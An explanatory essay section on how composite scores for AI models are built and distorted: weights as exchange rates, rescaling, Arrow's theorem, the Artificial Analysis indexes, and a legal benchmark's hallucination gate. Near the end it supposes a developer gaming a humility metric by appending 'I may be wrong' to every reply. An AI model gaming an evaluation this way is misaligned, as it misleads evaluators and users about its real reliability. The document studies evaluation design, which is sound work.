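| Average, but 0 if any score is below 0.45 | 0 | 0.670 | 0.683 | C |

The rules differ in how far a high score can make up for a low one. In an average it can do so completely, so A's humility makes up for its poor helpfulness. The geometric mean allows less of this, and an assistant that scores 0 on anything gets 0 overall. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index from an ordinary average to a geometric mean in 2010, partly so that high income could no longer fully offset poor health or schooling. Using the lowest score prevents any offsetting, but it ignores all the other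 scores. B would get the same 0.66 even if its helpfulness and calibration were perfect.

A gate doesn't change the average for assistants above the cut-off, so the result depends heavily on where the evaluator sets that cut-off. At 0.45, only A fails and C comes first, but at 0.55 C fails too, and B wins as the only assistant left.

All of these rules combine averages over many replies, which can hide whether the same replies are both humble and helpful. Suppose half of one assistant's replies are both humble and helpful and the other half are neither. Half of another assistant's replies are only humble and the other half are only helpful. Both assistants score 0.5 on both qualities, so every rule in the table gives them the same combined score. An evaluator can tell them apart by combining the two scores for each reply before averaging across replies, unless the combining rule is itself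 a plain average.

### Weights as prices

In a weighted average, an extra 0.01 of humility adds as much to the composite as this much extra helpfulness:

$$0.01 \times \frac{w_{\text{humility}}}{w_{\text{helpfulness}}}$$

The ratio of the weights determines how much helpfulness one unit of humility is worth. With equal weights, a 0.01 gain in humility offsets a 0.01 loss in helpfulness, so the composite stays the same. If helpfulness has double the weight, the same gain offsets only a 0.005 loss.

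The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that the weights in an average work as rates of exchange, setting how much a gain in one score makes up for a loss in another. People tend to read them as statements of importance instead, but the rate depends on the units. A rise of 0.01 in humility might mean one more admission of ignorance per 100 unanswerable questions, while 0.01 of helpfulness might mean a slightly better explanation in every reply. It is therefore better to set the weights by asking how many right answers users would give up to avoid one confident falsehood than by asking whether humility and helpfulness are equally important. The penalty for a wrong answer in a points scheme expresses the same tradeoff.

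In a geometric mean, the tradeoff between humility and helpfulness depends on the assistant's scores. With equal weights, a small gain in humility offsets a loss in helpfulness equal to that gain multiplied by the assistant's helpfulness and divided by its humility. The multiplier is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.4, for A and 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, for C. The same small gain in humility therefore offsets more than four times as much lost helpfulness for C as for A, which is sensible if humility matters most when an assistant has little of it.

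A small change in the weights can reverse a ranking. A leads C when the three scores are weighted equally, but that lead disappears when the weight on helpfulness rises from 33.3% to 35.3%, with the rest split evenly between humility and calibration. Few evaluators could justify choosing one of those weights over the other.

B can't come first in a weighted average, whatever the weights. A mixture of 48% of A's scores and 52% of C's has a humility of 0.716, a helpfulness of 0.686 and a calibration of 0.672, all higher than B's. The mixture's composite is therefore higher than B's, and because it lies between A's and C's, at least one of those two must also beat B. An evaluator who thinks B, the all-rounder, is the best of the three has to use a different rule.

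### How rescaling and overlap change the weights

Before combining scores, evaluators often stretch each one so that the worst assistant in the test gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Rescaling changes how much each score counts, even though it seems neutral. The calibration scores of the three assistants lie within 0.15 of each other, while their helpfulness scores span 0.55. After rescaling, those two differences count the same, so equal weights on the rescaled scores have the same effect as giving calibration 62% of the weight on the original ones.

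The rescaled scores also depend on which assistants are in the test. Suppose the evaluator adds a weak fourth assistant, with a humility of 0.10, a helpfulness of 0.45 and a calibration of 0.10. The table gives the equal-weights averages with and without it.

| | Original scores | Rescaled, three assistants | Rescaled, four assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.670 | 0.444 | 0.682 |
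| C | 0.683 | 0.333 | 0.747 |
| Fourth assistant | – | – | 0.030 |

Rescaling alone moves C from second place to last. Adding an assistant that nobody would buy then reverses the order of A, B and C, although none of them has changed.

An evaluator can prevent the reversal by fixing the ends of the scale in advance. Artificial Analysis does this for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15% of its Intelligence Index. The test produces an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The company subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so new models don't change older scores. The width of the range still acts as a hidden weight. A 100-point Elo lead adds 0.75 points to a model's index score, and would add 1.5 if the company had divided by 1,000.

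Overlapping scores also change the weights. Suppose the evaluator replaces humility with restraint and avoidance, the two nearly identical scores in the Epistemic Honesty Quotient. If A scores 0.95 on each, B 0.66 and C 0.50, the four scores average 0.763 for A, 0.668 for B and 0.638 for C. A's lead over C grows from 0.017 to 0.125 because restraint is in effect counted twice and now has half the total weight.

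Splitting helpfulness into two nearly identical scores has the opposite effect. It effectively doubles the weight on helpfulness, so C comes first. An evaluator could therefore choose the winner while truthfully claiming to have weighted every score equally.

Şenol and colleagues keep both restraint and avoidance because a hedged attempt and an unhedged fabrication carry different risks. That is a good reason to report the two scores separately, but the evaluator should merge them or give them one shared weight in a composite.

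### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Evaluators can avoid the question of scale by using only rankings. Each measure ranks the assistants, and a voting rule combines the rankings as if the measures were voters and the assistants candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule has a flaw. With at least two voters and three candidates, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

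- It turns any combination of rankings into one complete and consistent ranking.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the result has A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two, and not on where they place C.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show what the flaws look like in a real benchmark. They used results for 23 language models on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, and treated accuracy, speed and brevity as voters. These are the results for three of the models in formal logic:

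| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Majority voting across the three measures therefore produces a cycle with no winner. A search over combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

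Averaging each model's ranks prevents circular rankings but violates the condition that a third candidate shouldn't change the order of two others. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models by average rank. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

The theorem doesn't apply to an average of numerical scores on a fixed scale, because the average uses the size of the differences, which rankings omit. Such an average always gives a consistent order, and the gap between A and C depends only on their own scores. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that Arrow's conditions exclude information about the size of differences, but adds that one can doubt whether this information exists when the criteria have different scales. The economist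 Amartya Sen proved that using numerical scores doesn't avoid the theorem's result if the zero point and unit of each scale are arbitrary. So the theorem doesn't show that a composite of humility and helpfulness is impossible, but an evaluator who averages them has to defend the claim that 0.1 of one is comparable to 0.1 of the other. Rescaling to the best and worst assistants in the test makes that claim implicitly, and adding the fourth assistant can then change the gap between A and C.

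Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied Arrow's theorem to multi-task benchmarks by treating each task as a voter. They found that the more the model rankings differ from task to task, the more easily irrelevant changes alter the final ranking. This is a problem for anyone who combines humility and helpfulness into one score, because the reason for measuring both is that they can rank models differently.

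Gordienko and colleagues reply that Arrow's theorem allows for every conceivable combination of rankings, while real measures follow patterns. In one such pattern, the models can be arranged along a line, for example from small to large, and each measure ranks models lower the further they are from its highest-ranked point. With an odd number of measures, majority voting then meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of models, measures and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

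Voting produced a consistent ranking less often as the measures became less alike. With three measures of accuracy, the ranking was always consistent, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it was consistent only 80.8% of the time. The models are old and none of the measures concerns humility, so these percentages may not apply to assistants. When voting fails, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other one head to head, and publishing a shortlist if there is none. Of 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, 40 gave a consistent ranking and 21 more had a model that beat every other one.

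A majority vote across the scores can produce a consistent ranking that is still a poor one. A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, on both humility and calibration, while the order is reversed on helpfulness, so the vote ranks A first. But it gives A's 0.15 lead over C in calibration the same weight as C's 0.55 lead over A in helpfulness.

### The prices in the Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is one minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. A one-point increase in accuracy therefore raises the index as much as a two-point drop in the hallucination rate. The weights were 8% and 4% in the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) released in June, so the company kept the same ratio while changing much else.

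That price is harder to interpret than it looks, because the number of right answers affects both parts. With $R$ right and $W$ wrong answers to $N$ questions, the test adds this many points to an index that runs to 100:

$$10\,\frac{R}{N} + 5\left(1 - \frac{W}{N-R}\right)$$

On the November figures from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 8.36 points, with about 68 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. If it replaced one "I don't know" with a right answer, its score would fall to 8.35. Accuracy would rise, but the same 22 errors would be divided by fewer failures (wrong answers plus "I don't know"s), which lowers the score slightly more than the added accuracy raises it. The published figures are rounded, so the true change could be about zero, but even then Fable would get no credit for the extra right answer. Gemini 4 Carbon, with about 59 right and 5 wrong, would gain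 0.08 points from the same improvement.

The amounts are tiny, and nobody would train a model to exploit them, but they show that evaluators should work out how each kind of reply changes a composite score before publishing it. A reader who saw only "10% accuracy, 5% non-hallucination" would not guess that a right answer could lower the total.

One set of weights can't suit everyone, so Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular fields. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives the weights for each index. The last column compares Carbon and Fable on the two components shown, assuming that their overall AA-Omniscience results hold in every field.

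| Index | Knowledge | Non-hallucination | Ahead on these two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 25% | 15% | Carbon, by 6 points |
| Legal | 30% | 15% | Carbon, by 6 |
| Healthcare and medical | 25% | 10% | Carbon, by 4 |
| Strategy and operations | 25% | 5% | Carbon, by 1 |
| Engineering | 30% | None | Fable, by 3 |
| Economics | 30% | None | Fable, by 3 |

Separate weights for each field are better than one general index, since a law firm and an engineering firm can reasonably want different models. But Artificial Analysis bases these weights on how often each capability appears in a field's work, which is a poor guide to how much harm a failure would do. An invented drug dose may be rare and still do more damage than an invented figure in a set of accounts, yet avoiding fabrication has less weight in healthcare than in finance. It has no separate weight in economics, although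 invented statistics would presumably trouble an economist as much as an accountant.

### Gates

An average lets an assistant offset an invented source by being helpful elsewhere. A gate prevents this. The Intelligence Index already uses gates inside some of its tests. For example, its test of office software gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule it had to follow.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, built with the legal AI firm Harvey, applies a stricter gate. The model reads case documents and writes memos, contracts and similar papers for 120 tasks. Three language models grade each piece of work against a rubric, typically with about 55 criteria. Each grader gives credit only if the work meets every criterion, and the task earns no credit from any grader if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of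 substance. Artificial Analysis originally reported just the share of tasks that met every criterion. It added the hallucination check after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly influenced which work lawyers preferred.

The check has two stages. One language model lists statements that appear false and quotes the evidence. Another re-examines each item, decides whether to uphold it, and grades its severity. The second stage matters because a single mistaken flag can remove all credit for a task.

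At the start of December 2026, the leaderboard included these models:

| Model | Rank | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 1 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 2 | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 4 | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 10 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |

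Muse Spark met more criteria than any other model in the top 15 but ranked tenth. A law firm that looked only at the share of criteria met would have picked a model that averages more than one seriously misleading statement per task. The gate doesn't explain the whole difference, because requiring a model to meet every criterion is already strict. If a model met 96% of criteria and its failures were independent, it would meet all 55 in only about 11% of tasks. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish how often models meet every criterion before the gate is applied, so the two effects can't be separated.

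The gate covers only claims that the case documents can confirm or contradict. It does not cover citations to case law or statutes, so an invented precedent, probably the best-known kind of legal hallucination, does not trigger it.

It also gives a model no incentive to abstain. A model can abandon a task as impossible, but that earns zero, the same as work with a material hallucination. Because a wrong answer carries no penalty, a model should always submit something to maximize its score. Most lawyers would rather have no memo than one that misstates the contract. To reflect that preference, the score for a material hallucination would have to be negative.

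For unverifiable questions, a gate that sets the score to zero suits failures that no other merit can excuse, such as a made-up source. It is too coarse for matters of degree, such as overconfidence. A slightly overconfident reply deserves a lower score, but a zero would rate it the same as a complete fabrication.

### Choosing and training with one number

The best argument for a composite is that anyone choosing between assistants has to weigh the scores against each other anyway. A buyer who picks A over C has decided that A's extra humility and calibration are worth more than 0.55 of helpfulness, even if nobody wrote down the weights. A published formula at least lets others see the weights and object to them. Artificial Analysis says its index may not suit every use, but considers it more useful for comparing language models than any other single measure.

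Training makes the need for a single score more pressing, because reinforcement learning requires one number as the reward. Damani and colleagues used a reward that combines correctness with a calibration penalty. A developer who instead asks for the most helpful model that makes confident errors on less than 5% of questions still has to weigh those errors against helpfulness, because the training method must find a penalty that keeps them below the limit.

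The argument against a composite score is that it discards information a particular user needs. A and C differ by only 0.017 on the equal-weights average, even though one would frustrate a help desk and the other would endanger a pharmacy.

A single score is also easier to game. Suppose C's developer adds "I may be wrong" to every reply, and a careless grader counts this as perfect humility. Even if helpfulness falls to 0.85, C's average rises from 0.683 to 0.817. C would then rank first under every rule in the first table of results except the one that takes the lowest score. Changing the rule does little to fix a composite when one of its parts is badly measured. With separate scores, a reader could notice that humility had jumped while calibration stayed at 0.60.

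Evaluators can reduce these problems, though each remedy has limits.

Fixing the weights before seeing any results, as Şenol and colleagues did, stops an evaluator from choosing weights that favour a particular model, but it doesn't ensure that the weights are right. The evaluator also has to fix the scale, the rule and the list of measures, since any of these can change the winner. This is hard to do for commercial indexes because the tests become too easy for newer models. The Intelligence Index went through eight versions between June and November 2026. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the graders for three of its tests, including AA-Omniscience, and reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings. Larger revisions make totals from different months incomparable. The researcher Sebastian Raschka keeps a profile of each model's strengths by category next to the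 total, which preserves some of the detail the total loses.

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a result depends on the evaluator's choices. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, A has the highest average of the three assistants 57% of the time, C 43% and B never. Reporting these percentages is more honest than reporting only that A won by 0.017. An evaluator should also vary the questions. Gordienko and colleagues recalculated their rankings on random resamples of the exam questions, and the original winner beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples on average. The whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%, so readers can usually trust first place more than the order below it.

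The evaluator can then publish a range of ranks for each assistant instead of a single rank. This is necessary for the legal benchmark because its 120 tasks and three graders produce only 360 verdicts per model. The models in third, fourth and fifth place scored 13.3%, 13.1% and 12.8%, or 48, 47 and 46 favourable verdicts, so one changed verdict could create a tie between neighbours.

If the weights can take any value, the range of possible ranks can be too wide to help, since A and C could each finish anywhere from first to last. But a buyer rarely needs exact weights to narrow the range. A has the highest average if humility matters at least 1.25 times as much as helpfulness, whatever weight calibration gets, and C has the highest average if helpfulness gets at least half the total weight. A pharmacy and a pub quiz team could each judge whether either condition fits its needs without a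 formula, so an evaluator who published these two conditions with the separate scores would let both of them choose.
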